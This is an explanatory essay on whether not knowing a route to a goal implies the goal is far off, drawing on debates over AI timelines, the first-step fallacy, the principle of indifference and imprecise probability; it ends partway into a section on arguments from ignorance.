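# Does Not Knowing How to Solve a Problem Mean the Solution Is Far Away?

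## The argument and what "not knowing how" can mean

Forecasters often have to estimate how long a goal will take when nobody yet knows how to reach it. A common argument is that because nobody knows how, the goal must be far off. This argument has no standard name, so this report calls it the unknown-direction objection. The usual reply, the symmetry argument, is that people who do not know the route to a goal do not know its length either, so the route could as easily be short as long. Versions of this dispute in artificial intelligence (AI) go back to the 1960s, but the same reasoning applies to fusion power or to an unproved conjecture in mathematics.

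In a conversation recorded in 2009 and later transcribed by volunteers as *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Aaronson disagreed widely about when people would build an AI able to improve itself until it far exceeded human intelligence. Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), expected such an AI within one to ten decades, "probably on the lower side of that". Aaronson, who taught electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, thought a few thousand years more reasonable. He did think such an AI was compatible with the laws of physics as he understood them, and he could find no reason in principle why it couldn't be built.

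When asked for his reasons, Aaronson pointed to how little progress AI research had made in fifty years. He recalled stories of researchers in the 1960s who thought computer vision could be an undergraduate's summer project, and added that anyone building an intelligent machine is competing with a billion years of evolution. These are arguments from slow progress and apparent difficulty, so he was not relying only on the objection that we don't know how to do it. Yudkowsky then suggested that Aaronson's figure was hardly an estimate of time, and that Aaronson had converted a feeling of great difficulty into an equally impressive number of years. Aaronson called this "basically correct", and said that the answer depended among other things on which basic concepts he had not yet understood. This concession brings him much closer to the objection. Yudkowsky gave no derivation for his own figure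 either, as Aaronson hinted, and both men agreed that they were largely disagreeing about their starting assumptions.

### The objection in standard form

Written out, the objection has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody today knows a route to the goal, meaning a sequence of steps that would lead from present knowledge to a solution.
2. If nobody knows a route to a goal, the goal is probably far away.
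3. So the goal is probably far away.

People on both sides can often accept the first premise. For example, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that no one yet knew how to give machines the core knowledge of space, time and causality that human infants have. She did not infer a date from this. To do so, she would have needed something like the second premise, which the short form of the objection leaves out.

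The second premise generalises about how long problems take to solve, and it needs its own support. A defender could offer a record of past problems in which those without a known route to a solution mostly took a long time, or a reason to think that people can normally see a solution coming when it is near. The premise needs the word "probably", because otherwise a single problem solved soon after everyone had been at a loss would refute it. With that word, it is an empirical claim, and its plausibility depends on what "far" and "know" mean.

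### The terms, with a leaking roof

Suppose a stain appears on a ceiling and the homeowner does not know where the water gets in. The route is finding the entry point, buying the part and fitting it. The difficulty is the total work, say six hours of a roofer's labour. The distance is the calendar time until the ceiling stays dry. If the roofer can come for only two hours each Saturday, the job takes three Saturdays. A second roofer would shorten the distance without changing the difficulty.

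The owner guesses from earlier leaks that there is a 40% chance of a cracked tile (dry within two days), a 40% chance of bad flashing round the chimney (two weeks) and a 20% chance of a hidden pipe (three months). These probabilities, held before any inspection, are the prior. The median is the time by which the chance of success reaches 50%. Here it is two weeks, because the chance is only 40% after two days but 80% after two weeks. Other percentiles are defined the same way, so the 25th is two days and the 90th is three months.

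Now the owner replaces the tile, and the next rain wets the ceiling again. This rules out the tile, and the other probabilities scale up to two thirds for the chimney and one third for the pipe. These updated probabilities are called the posterior. The median is still two weeks, but the 75th percentile has risen from two weeks to three months. An owner who asked only for a single best estimate would not notice the change.

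A problem's difficulty tells us even less about how far away its solution is when yearly effort changes. At constant effort, a problem ten times as hard takes ten times as long. If a field's yearly effort has long been doubling every five years and continues to do so, the harder problem takes only about seventeen years longer than the easier one. So someone who has shown that a problem is enormously hard still has to estimate how fast people will work on it before concluding anything about when it will be solved.

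### Four conclusions that people run together

"It is far" means that most of the probability lies beyond some distant date, such as an 80% chance that the wait is longer than a century. "It is not near" is the weaker claim that little probability lies before some early date. A forecast with a 5% chance in the next ten years and a median of forty years fits this claim. The two are easy to confuse. MIRI's 2013 post *When Will AI Be Created?* discusses a 1973 survey in which the experts' most common answer on adult-level machine intelligence was "more than 50 years", and notes that this answer covers both several decades and thousands of years.

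"We cannot say" is a third position, and it conflicts with the first, because someone who cannot say when a problem will be solved cannot also say that the solution is far off. Their 10th and 90th percentile estimates of the solution date would be far apart. MIRI put numbers on a view of this kind. It held that nobody could reasonably be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. Accepting both limits still commits a person to a more than 30% chance that AI arrives within 100 years, and a more than 30% chance that it takes at least 30.

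"Nothing need be done yet" is a claim about action, so it doesn't follow from a forecast alone. It also depends on what is at stake, how long preparation would take and whether early work would be useful. Suppose preparation takes fifteen years and there is a 10% chance that the thing arrives sooner than that. Waiting then means accepting at least a 10% chance of being late, whatever the median forecast is, and whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm being late would do. MIRI accepted that people could turn to other priorities if they were pretty confident that AI was thousands of years away. Aaronson's estimate hardly justifies that confidence, since he offered the number "as a game". In the comments on *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, his blog post about the conversation, he called the questions "pretty important" and gave that as his reason for debating them.

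### Kinds of not knowing

The first premise, that nobody knows how, can be true in several rather different situations.

People in a field may not have even a plan worth trying. Somebody must then think of one before anyone can carry it out. If any conceivable method would take ten years to build, this supports the view that the solution is at least ten years away. It gives little guidance beyond that, because nobody knows when somebody will have the missing idea.

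The owner of the leaking house is in a better position, with several routes left to try. The problem is solved when the fastest route that works is completed, and people can often estimate how long each would take to try. A forecast then averages the timescales of the routes, weighting each by the chance that things go that way. Aaronson reasoned like this about a scenario he knew from Yudkowsky's writing, in which nine people in a basement do some mathematics that suddenly produces a superintelligence. He said that if it happened that way, he had no intuition that it could not happen within twenty years. He only presumed that it would not happen that way, because most technological change in his experience was a global effort. Part of the gap between decades and millennia was therefore a disagreement about how likely each route is, which two people can argue about piece by piece.

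When there is a single route to a solution and one step is missing, people are tempted to count the finished steps, but if nearly all the difficulty is in the missing step, they can learn almost nothing about the time left from having finished nine out of ten. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation, described how its researchers solved many problems in their first years and felt that a working system was close. They had solved the simplest problems, and the "few" that remained were "very hard indeed". Dreyfus (1965) quotes this account in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* and adds that five government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars in the ten years after the first mechanical dictionary. Choosing the right word from its context was still an unsolved problem.

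Sometimes the doubt is whether the goal is possible at all. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) raised this doubt about translation without human help. Suppose there is a 50% chance that something is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance of success within twenty years. The overall chance of success within twenty years is then 25%, and the forecast has no median date, because the chance of success never exceeds 50% however long people wait. Someone who doubts that a goal is possible can therefore consistently assign a substantial probability to achieving it within two decades.

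People can also easily mistake the limits of a method for the limits of a goal. Alchemists could not turn lead into gold because no chemical process can. But as Dreyfus remarked, people did get gold from lead about three hundred years later, once they worked with the atomic nucleus. In 2021, Mitchell listed translating sentences between hundreds of languages among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines, though this does not show that machines had met Bar-Hillel's stricter standard for translation.

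Knowing that a goal is possible does not bring it nearer either. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early anthology on AI, wrote that no evidence, argument or proof had ever shown an insurmountable hurdle on the way to human intelligence. Dreyfus replied by rewriting their sentence for a fifteenth-century alchemist seeking the philosopher's stone. Aaronson's "no reason of principle" likewise rules out "never" but gives no indication of when the goal will be reached.

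Finally, one person's ignorance is weaker evidence than a whole field's. Someone who says "I do not see how anyone could do this" is mostly reporting what they have read and tried. To conclude that nobody knows how, they also have to know what everyone else is doing, and outsiders often do not. Secrecy makes this harder, though Aaronson thought secret efforts by a few people were very rare and named the Manhattan Project as the exception. A field's ignorance is stronger evidence if many able people have searched for a long time than if hardly anyone has looked. Informed people may also disagree about how much the field knows. Aaronson considered whether to shift his estimate because people whose judgment he respected expected AI within decades, but said he had not yet found a compelling enough reason to.

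### Hard tasks with a price and hard tasks without one

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, written for the Global Priorities Project, discusses how to choose between problems when nobody knows the odds of success. For some problems, nobody knows the difficulty even to within a factor of ten. Examples are building an economically efficient fusion reactor and settling the Goldbach conjecture, which states that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Cotton-Barratt put machine superintelligence and a concrete description of human values in the same group. Giving a laptop to every child is hard too, but anyone can estimate the cost. With, say, two billion children and 200 dollars a laptop, the bill is 400 billion dollars, and if both figures are wrong by a factor of two, the total is still right to within a factor of four.

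People can estimate how long a known task will take when they have done it many times, as with handing out laptops or proofreading. Someone who has proofread single pages can estimate the time for another page fairly well, and for a long book even better, because the estimation errors average out over many pages. A research question needs answering only once. The first answer may take enormous effort and repeating it is trivial, so people never build up a record from which to estimate how long the first will take.

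Cotton-Barratt treated a problem's difficulty as a threshold D, the amount of resources people must spend to solve it. He also offered a test for real ignorance of D's order of magnitude. A person passes if, for every amount X, they put at most 30% probability on D lying between X and ten times X. To pass, they must spread their belief over more than a thousandfold range, because a thousandfold range splits into three tenfold bands, and if it held all the probability, at least one band would hold a third or more.

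Aaronson described his own uncertainty as being "in the exponent": it could be hundreds of years or tens of thousands. That range spans a factor of a few hundred, but in years rather than resources, so the comparison is loose. His forecast is distant because the range starts at hundreds of years, not because it is wide. Someone just as uncertain but without that floor would have to give the coming decades some probability. Uncertainty about the order of magnitude cannot justify the floor, so the forecast depends entirely on his reasons for it, which were the slow progress of AI and the head start of evolution.

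People who don't know how to solve a problem can sometimes still know that it won't be solved very soon. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that we needn't take seriously the chance that an extra 100 dollars today will solve fusion today, because people can see enough of the problem to know that the solution is not imminent. A defender of the objection can build on this, but it is unclear how far ahead people can see in this way. It is much safer to claim that fusion won't be solved this afternoon than that it won't be solved within thirty years.

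### The first-step fallacy

Aaronson judged how much work remained partly by how much had been done, and optimists who extrapolate from rapid progress do the same. Both assume that the work so far leads toward the solution. In a 1965 paper, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the optimists for this assumption. Feigenbaum and Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus objected that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. The climber does get closer to the moon, but he can't reach it by climbing trees and will eventually have to come down and try something else.

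Dreyfus later called the mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Bar-Hillel. As Mitchell quotes him, it is the claim that researchers have been inching along a continuum toward AI since their first work on computer intelligence, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

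Dreyfus's 1965 paper described many optimistic predictions about AI. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960 the program he had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but they were not. Dreyfus asked whether the field was on a continuum, as when a body approaches the speed of light and each further gain takes more energy, or faced a discontinuity, like a man climbing a tree to reach the moon. On a continuum, past progress still helps to estimate how much effort remains, even if it is enormous, but the climber can't use his height to estimate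 what it would take to build a rocket.

Dreyfus's answer was discontinuity, and he concluded that significant progress in areas such as chess and natural language had to wait for computers of an entirely different sort. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused him of reviving "the old game of generating curious arguments". Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted, but it was a digital computer and not the different kind of machine Dreyfus had thought necessary. The claim that an approach won't lead to a solution is also a forecast, and it can be wrong.

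Even if researchers are working in the wrong direction, this supports the unknown-direction objection less than one might expect. Their progress so far would not show how much work remains, so neither optimists nor pessimists could extrapolate from it. Fifty years of slow progress with a method that doesn't work are poor evidence of how fast people would progress with one that does. Those years do suggest that the right direction is hard to find, but that is a different argument and needs its own evidence about how widely people searched.

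In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell updated the account of the fallacy for the era of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data. She listed it first among four errors behind overconfident AI forecasts. Her examples were claims that Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 were each a step toward something much more general. Like Dreyfus, she argued that such claims overlook the obstacle of common sense. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in an online discussion of the paper. He accepted that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little, but it seemed misguided to him to deny that GPT-3 was a step toward general intelligence.

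The later dispute over whether AI needs a new paradigm, a basic method other than the large language model, depends on the same point. Mitchell herself raised the difficulty when she asked how anyone could assess actual progress toward human-level AI, but she left the question open. No one can be certain that a step leads to human-level AI without knowing how to get there. A partial check is to see whether a method keeps working as the tasks become less like those it started with. The mechanical dictionaries of the 1950s failed that check as soon as the right translation of a word depended on its context.

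## Whether uncertainty about the route cuts both ways

If researchers may be heading in the wrong direction, neither optimists nor pessimists can extrapolate from the researchers' progress. The symmetry argument, set out below, applies the same reasoning to the route itself.

1. Nobody today knows a route to the goal.
2. People who don't know a route don't know how long it is.
3. People who don't know how long a route is have no reason to think it long rather than short.
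4. So not knowing a route is no reason to think that the goal is far away.

Both sides accept the first premise. The second is nearly true, although people can know limits on a route's length without knowing the route. For example, nobody expects fusion to be solved today. The third holds only for people who have no other evidence, and Aaronson had the slow progress of AI and the head start of evolution. If those are good reasons to think the solution is far away, they are good reasons whether or not anyone knows a route.

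Someone who says the uncertainty "cuts both ways" may mean only the conclusion above, that ignorance doesn't favour "far". They may also mean that a person who doesn't know the route should give more probability to dates on both sides of their best guess. Or they may mean that near and far are equally probable. People switch between these claims, but an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

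The claim that ignorance doesn't favour "far" is still a valid reply to the unknown-direction objection, because the objection needs separate support for its step from ignorance to distance. But the reply is not a reason to expect the goal soon. It only removes one argument for a distant date.

### What happens when a forecast widens

Suppose a forecaster's median for some invention is 40 years, with 80% of the probability between 20 and 80 years. If the probabilities follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of success within ten years is about 0.5%. The forecaster then realises that nobody knows the route, keeps the median at 40 years and widens the 80% range to between 4 and 400 years. The chance of success within ten years rises from about 0.5% to 22%, and so does the chance that the wait exceeds 160 years.

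In this example, the average wait has risen from about 46 years to about 200, because an early surprise can shorten the wait by at most 40 years while a late one can add hundreds. So people who say that ignorance should lengthen the expected wait are right, and so are those who say it should make us take the next decade more seriously.

Widening the range also makes people with short forecasts less confident that success will come soon. A forecaster with a median of 5 years and an 80% range from 2.5 to 10 years is 90% sure of success within a decade. If they widen the range to between six months and 50 years while keeping the same median, that falls to 65%.

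For AI, Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 MIRI post gives concrete reasons for a wide range. It lists eight developments that could change the pace. Four would mostly slow AI down: an end to the steady fall in computing prices, a shortage of easy discoveries, a collapse of society, and a growing reluctance to build such machines. The other four would mostly speed it up: a breakthrough in neuroscience, drugs or implants that make scientists more capable, quantum computing, and a shock like the launch of Sputnik that sets off a race. Muehlhauser said that nobody knows which of these will happen or in what order. Some are much more likely than others, so the two groups don't necessarily cancel out.

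Not knowing the route is therefore a reason to widen a forecast in both directions, but only under two conditions. The original forecast must have been too narrow, because a forecaster who has already allowed for not knowing the route has no reason to do so again. It must also be possible for the solution to arrive well before the median date. If any conceivable method would take at least ten years to build and the median is twelve, nearly all the extra spread goes to later dates.

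### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

In the 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander named a related mistake. The safe uncertainty fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander wrote that for years people had made this mistake about AI. They had no idea when advanced AI would arrive and concluded that it would not arrive soon.

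As a counterexample, he pointed to the years since 2017, when AI advanced faster than most people expected. He thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, "sort of qualifies" as artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, which most people had thought was decades away. Many would deny that GPT-4 was AGI, but even without that claim, his example still shows capabilities arriving early. He concluded only that the answer "sometimes" turns out to be "soon", and a single case can't show how often that happens.

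His main target was an essay by the economist Tyler Cowen on the blog Marginal Revolution (the "MR" of Alexander's title). The Free Press reprinted it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). It is about AI's effects on the world, particularly existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future. Cowen expected the upheaval to begin "probably pretty soon". He called existential risk "a distant possibility", meaning that it was improbable, not that AI was a long way off.

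Cowen's argument is stronger than the short statement of the fallacy suggests. He began by pointing out that nobody had much idea what would follow when the printing press and fossil fuels were new, and that people can predict the effects of radical technologies only over the short term, and imperfectly even then. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely.

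He then gave a reason to distrust arguments for catastrophe in particular. Destruction is easier to describe than a good outcome, which requires explaining how a whole society would work. A person who reasons about the future from scratch will therefore grow more pessimistic the longer they continue, whatever the truth is.

Finally, Cowen argued that nobody can choose to keep things as they are. In his view, the stability that most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so the choice is between an uncertain future with the benefits of AI and an uncertain future without them. He thought the good would considerably outweigh the bad, though he still expected a great deal of bad, and he had funded some work on AI safety. He based his optimism on earlier technologies and on his view of the alternatives, so Alexander's summary, "therefore, it'll be fine", leaves out much of the argument.

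Alexander said he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's case, and tried three. One was that inventions rarely kill everyone, so the starting probability should be very low. He answered that about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture had not killed humanity, but that in about a dozen cases where a more intelligent species succeeded another, the successor wiped out its predecessor. Choosing which set of cases to use takes as much argument as the original question. Online forecasters call this exchange "reference class tennis", where a reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to calculate a rate.

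Possible outcomes aren't equally specific or equally likely, so extinction doesn't have a 1% chance just because it is one of a hundred. Alexander imagined a hundred-mile alien starship approaching Earth and pointed out that, if we counted outcomes this way, anyone could make it seem safer by inventing more stories about why it had come. He also rejected the idea that an unproved danger has a probability of zero, recalling the doctors who dismissed human-to-human spread of the new coronavirus because nobody had yet studied it.

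None of this answers Cowen's claim that stability is no longer an option, which is more about the choices people have than the odds. His warning about easily told stories is also a fair reason to discount some arguments for doom. But a broad outcome isn't necessarily unlikely just because every specific scenario is, and the same applies to dates. If a problem has a 2% chance of being solved in each year that it remains unsolved, success in any given year is unlikely, but the chance of success is 18% within ten years and slightly over half within 35.

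The bias Cowen described may also affect forecasts of dates, though I would not expect it always to push them in the same direction. People inside a field can easily describe how today's work might lead to success, while outsiders can list the obstacles but can't describe an idea that nobody has had yet.

### Fifty per cent for everything

Alexander wanted Cowen to name a number. He ended by arguing that someone totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone who gives a different figure is using some further information and should say what it is.

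The rule breaks down when applied to dates. Suppose someone has no idea when a problem will be solved and gives 50% to "solved by 2030". They have no more idea about "solved by 2060", so they give that 50% too. But a problem solved by 2030 is also solved by 2060, so the two probabilities can be equal only if there is no chance of a solution from 2031 to 2060. If they also give 50% to "solved by 2100", they are implying certainty that the solution won't come from 2031 to 2100, even though they claimed to have no idea when it would come.

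*What makes a probability question well defined part II* uses a die to make the same point. If the chance of a 2 is 50% because "we either roll a 2 or we don't", every other face also has a 50% chance, and the six chances add up to 300% instead of 100%.

Alexander could reply that he was talking about a statement made of nonsense words, and that anyone who knows 2030 comes before 2060 is no longer totally uncertain. That defends the bloxors example well, but it means the rule doesn't apply to timelines. The rule is also hard to reconcile with his objection to counting alien scenarios, because splitting the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't" and giving each a 50% probability is the same method with two scenarios instead of a hundred. He is still right to demand that people state their reasons, and that applies as much to someone who says 50% as to someone who says 1%.

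### Equal weights depend on the scale

Philosophers call the rule behind the 50% figure the principle of indifference. In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) says that if we have no grounds for preferring any of several outcomes, we should believe each of them equally. This works well for dice, but John Maynard Keynes, who gave the principle its name, showed how it goes wrong. If all we know about a man is that he comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, the principle gives a probability of one third that he comes from France. If we instead list the options as France and the British Isles, that probability rises to one half, even though we have learned nothing new about him.

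The trouble is worse with dates, because people can measure a wait on many scales. Suppose we know only that a solution is between 1 and 1,000 years away. If we give each year equal probability, there is about a 1% chance that the solution comes within the first ten years. The chance rises to 33% if we use a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000 years).

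We could also be uncertain about speed. If people cover a constant share of the route each year, and every share from a thousandth to the whole is equally likely, they have about a 90% chance of finishing within ten years.

| What gets equal weight | Within 10 years | Median wait | More than 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year of waiting | 1% | 500 years | 90% |
| Each doubling of the wait | 33% | 32 years | 33% |
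| Each slice of yearly speed | 90% | 2 years | 1% |

All three forecasters claim to be equally ignorant. A forecast also depends on the shortest and longest waits considered possible. If the longest is a million years, giving each doubling of the wait equal probability puts only a 17% chance on the first ten years.

It is hard to justify a scale for waiting times from ignorance alone, even one based on doublings, which treats short and long waits evenly. Norton explains why with an old puzzle about a glass of wine and water. We know only that the ratio of water to wine is between one half and two. If we spread probability evenly over that ratio, there is a two-thirds chance that the glass holds more water than wine. If we spread it evenly over the ratio of wine to water instead, there is a two-thirds chance that it holds more wine. The two descriptions mirror each other exactly, so nothing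 in either could justify preferring it.

Equal weight per doubling gives the same answer under both descriptions, but so do arbitrarily many other distributions. Norton then takes a quantity known only to lie between 0 and 1, and shows that it can be redescribed in so many equally good ways that no probability distribution gives consistent answers under all of them. The physicist E. T. Jaynes had tried to settle a similar question by requiring that a change of units make no difference, which leads to equal weight per doubling. Norton objected that someone measuring in minutes and someone measuring in seconds are not in the same position, because both know that one number will be sixty times the other.

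Philosophers still disagree about the principle of indifference. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, argues that people start out not knowing the odds and have to work to reach a position where they can treat something as a known risk, whereas traditional indifference principles assume they start there. Wilcox (2019), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, defends a version of the principle with a thought experiment in which an agent should become less confident in each outcome as the number of possible outcomes grows.

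That seems right for a list of separate outcomes such as suspects or lottery tickets. But a wait isn't already divided into outcomes, so someone must decide how to divide it before applying the principle. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, finds exactly two strategies for such puzzles, which amount to separating different questions that share one wording or making the single question determinate. For an unsolved problem, either strategy would require reasons for choosing a scale.

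The claim that near and far are equally probable therefore fails as a general rule. A person can always define "near" and "far" so that each has half the probability, by dividing the future at their median estimate, but they still have to work out where that median is. Someone who says there is a fifty-fifty chance of a solution within 30 years has made a forecast and needs reasons for it.

### Ignorance without a single probability

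Norton concludes that complete ignorance isn't a probability distribution. In his account, a completely ignorant person gives the same degree of belief to every claim that could be either true or false. That value means neither belief nor disbelief, and such values don't add together the way probabilities do.

He argues for this with a story about a coded message and two codebooks. The code for "sea" in one book means "not sea" in the other. Someone who knows nothing about the message and then learns that the sender used the other book has no reason to change their degree of belief in what it says. So they must believe "sea" and "not sea" equally. The same reasoning applies to more complicated claims, such as "land or sea".

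This solves the problem about 2030 and 2060. "Solved by 2030", "solved by 2060" and "solved between the two" all get the same value, without implying that nothing can happen in between. Alexander's 50% for everything is roughly what you get when you force this state into probabilities, which don't fit it.

However, Norton's state of ignorance is of little use to a forecaster. Norton himself notes that it resists Bayesian updating, the usual way of revising probabilities given new evidence, and asks whether such a state could arise in any non-trivial problem. His example is a logic for certain physical systems whose behaviour isn't determined in advance. Nobody thinking about fusion or AI is that ignorant, because they know that people have tried for decades and failed, and they know something about what was tried.

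Norton's criticism of probabilities is more useful here than his replacement for them. In *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, Benétreau-Dupin (2014) summarises his criticism that Bayesians can't distinguish neutral evidence from evidence against a claim. In the table above, equal weight per year gives a solution within ten years only a 1% chance. Nobody has found any evidence against an early solution, so this apparently strong case against one comes entirely from the choice of scale.

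Benétreau-Dupin prefers imprecise probability, which represents a person's belief by a set of probability distributions. It is generally consistent with Norton's picture of ignorance, although it can't accommodate his condition about claims and their negations in its original form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* traces the idea that some probabilities have no number to Keynes, who wrote in 1921 that nobody could put a number on the probability of every argument.

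If the set consists of the three distributions in the table, the chance of a solution within ten years is anywhere between 1% and 90%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes learning from evidence as updating each distribution in the set separately. If ten years pass without a solution, the chance of one in the following ten years becomes 1% with equal weight per year, 15% with equal weight per doubling and 51% with equal weight on speed. The top of the range has fallen from 90% to 51%, while the bottom is still 1%. The entry warns that the lowest and highest figures leave out part of what the person believes. For example, all three distributions make a solution within twenty years at least as probable as one within ten, but this can't be worked out from the two ranges alone because they overlap.

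If the set contains every possible distribution, some of them respond so little to evidence that no ordinary evidence moves the range, and the person never learns anything. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of imprecise beliefs avoids the problem. But anyone who leaves out the unresponsive distributions is making a judgment about what is reasonable, and so is no longer completely ignorant. Norton was dissatisfied with sets of probabilities for another reason, which was that he thought it indirect to imitate ignorance with probabilities when they obey rules that ignorance doesn't.

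People also have to act, and a range of probabilities isn't always enough to decide what to do. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the chance of a solution within ten years is above 5%. If the range is 10% to 40%, all of it is above 5%, so people can decide without choosing a single number. If the range is 1% to 90%, some of it is below 5%, so they need better evidence or a further rule, such as guarding against the worst case.

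The philosopher Adam Elga argued that only single probabilities, not ranges, guide a series of choices well. A person might be offered two bets, one after the other. The first wins 15 dollars if people solve a problem by 2060 and loses 10 if they don't, and the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both makes 5 dollars for certain. A person with a single probability will always find at least one of the bets attractive. A person whose range runs from 10% to 90% may refuse both, because each has an expected loss at some probabilities in that range, and so miss the certain 5 dollars. Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga hasn't established his case.

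In a thesis that favours imprecise probabilities, Bradley compared several rules for deciding with them and concluded that deciding under such severe uncertainty is "inevitably difficult". I think people making forecasts about an unsolved problem can decline to give a single number, but if they want their uncertainty to affect a decision, they have to give at least some bounds and be ready to defend them.

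### Who has to show what

In arguments about AI, people often treat a distant date as the default and ask those who expect an early one to prove their case. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, took this demand seriously in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He thought "that's too wild" was a reasonable first reaction to an early date, and he had shared it. He suggested that this reaction usually rests on a simple way of looking at the claim that makes it seem very improbable. If a founder says their company will be the next Google, we think of all the other founders whose companies were not. This comparison gives a prior probability, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to overcome it.

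The size of the burden of proof depends heavily on the prior. Karnofsky gave a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. Counting past and future centuries alike gives a prior between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and if civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior falls below 1 in 10 million. He argued that a prior of about 1 in 1,000 was fairer because we live unusually early and in unusual times. His estimate was still about a hundred times higher, and he accepted that he had a burden of proof to meet.

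For dates, Karnofsky used an Open Philanthropy report that estimated the chance of AGI from little more than how long and how hard people had tried without success. Its best guesses in 2021 were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. His own figures for those years were more than 10%, about 50% and about two thirds. He called the report's figures "not much lower", which is fair for 2036, but to get from 13% to 50% by 2060 he needed evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by almost seven.

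The same report offers a check on Muehlhauser's bounds, which rule out 70% confidence that AI is less than 30 years away and 70% confidence that it is more than 100 years away. The bounds are loose enough that a person could put 65% on either range and satisfy both. Karnofsky's forecast satisfies them easily, but the report's best guess probably violates the second. It leaves 80% for dates after 2100, and if its probabilities keep rising at their 2060–2100 pace, about 76% lies more than 100 years away.

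So a forecast designed to use very little information about AI would count as overconfident by Muehlhauser's standard. His bounds must therefore depend partly on what he believed about AI, not just on ignorance, and he acknowledged that he hadn't set out his reasoning in detail.

In a more recent exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow Bouchard relied on ignorance about the route to AGI to support a very confident forecast. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. Bouchard thought that AGI would take some paradigm other than large language models, that nobody knew what it would be, and that there was "no telling how long it will take to be discovered". Even if someone discovered it soon, Bouchard considered it extremely unlikely to lead to working AGI within seven years.

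Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also doubts that language models will become AGI, replied that "nobody can possibly know" is no reason to think that developing AGI within seven years is extremely improbable. He pointed out how far language models had come in the seven years since 2018, and said he would start somewhere near 50-50. Bouchard answered that this progress hadn't produced AGI, so it couldn't show that seven years was enough. Byrnes agreed that it proved nothing, but he was asking what the other side's confidence was based on.

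Bouchard called that "a reasonable complaint" and said the estimate had been an intuition from watching AI progress. Bouchard then pointed to the roughly forty years between the invention of backpropagation, the method for training neural networks, and its striking success in image recognition. Bouchard also cited AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate that his own research plan would need at least a decade and probably much more. These reasons are relevant, and if they are good, they support a long development time without relying on the claim that nobody can know.

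Bouchard also cited the physicist David Deutsch's point that predicting the content of new science amounts to creating it, and concluded that guessing probabilities about new science was nearly pointless. If so, guessing 0.1% is just as pointless. Deutsch's point also concerns what people will discover, and someone can have a view about when a discovery is likely without knowing its content.

Byrnes could have given the same 50-50 odds for five years or fifteen, which is a weakness of every such figure. But he didn't insist on it, and later wrote that he wouldn't have bothered to reply if Bouchard had said "<20%" instead of "<0.1%". Suppose language models do fail and a new paradigm has a 20% chance of reaching AGI within seven years of its conception. To keep the overall chance by 2032 below 0.1%, Bouchard would need to be more than 99.5% sure that nobody had already conceived the right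 paradigm. Byrnes thought someone might have done so ten or more years ago, in work that few people had noticed because it hadn't yet produced impressive results.

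## When failing to see a route is evidence of distance

Byrnes thought that somebody might already have had the right idea for AGI without many people noticing. How often that happens affects what we can infer when we see no route to solving a problem. If people nearly always notice a promising route many years before it leads to a solution, then seeing none is strong evidence that the solution is far away. The evidence is weak if people often notice the route only shortly before the problem is solved.

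### A search that finds nothing

Scientists often argue from missing evidence. "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" can be a good argument if researchers have tested the drug properly. Logic textbooks have long listed this form of argument, the argument from ignorance, as a fallacy, with stock examples such as "ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't." Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, treated such arguments as matters of probability. On their account, the textbook examples are weak because of their content, and other arguments of the same form can be strong.

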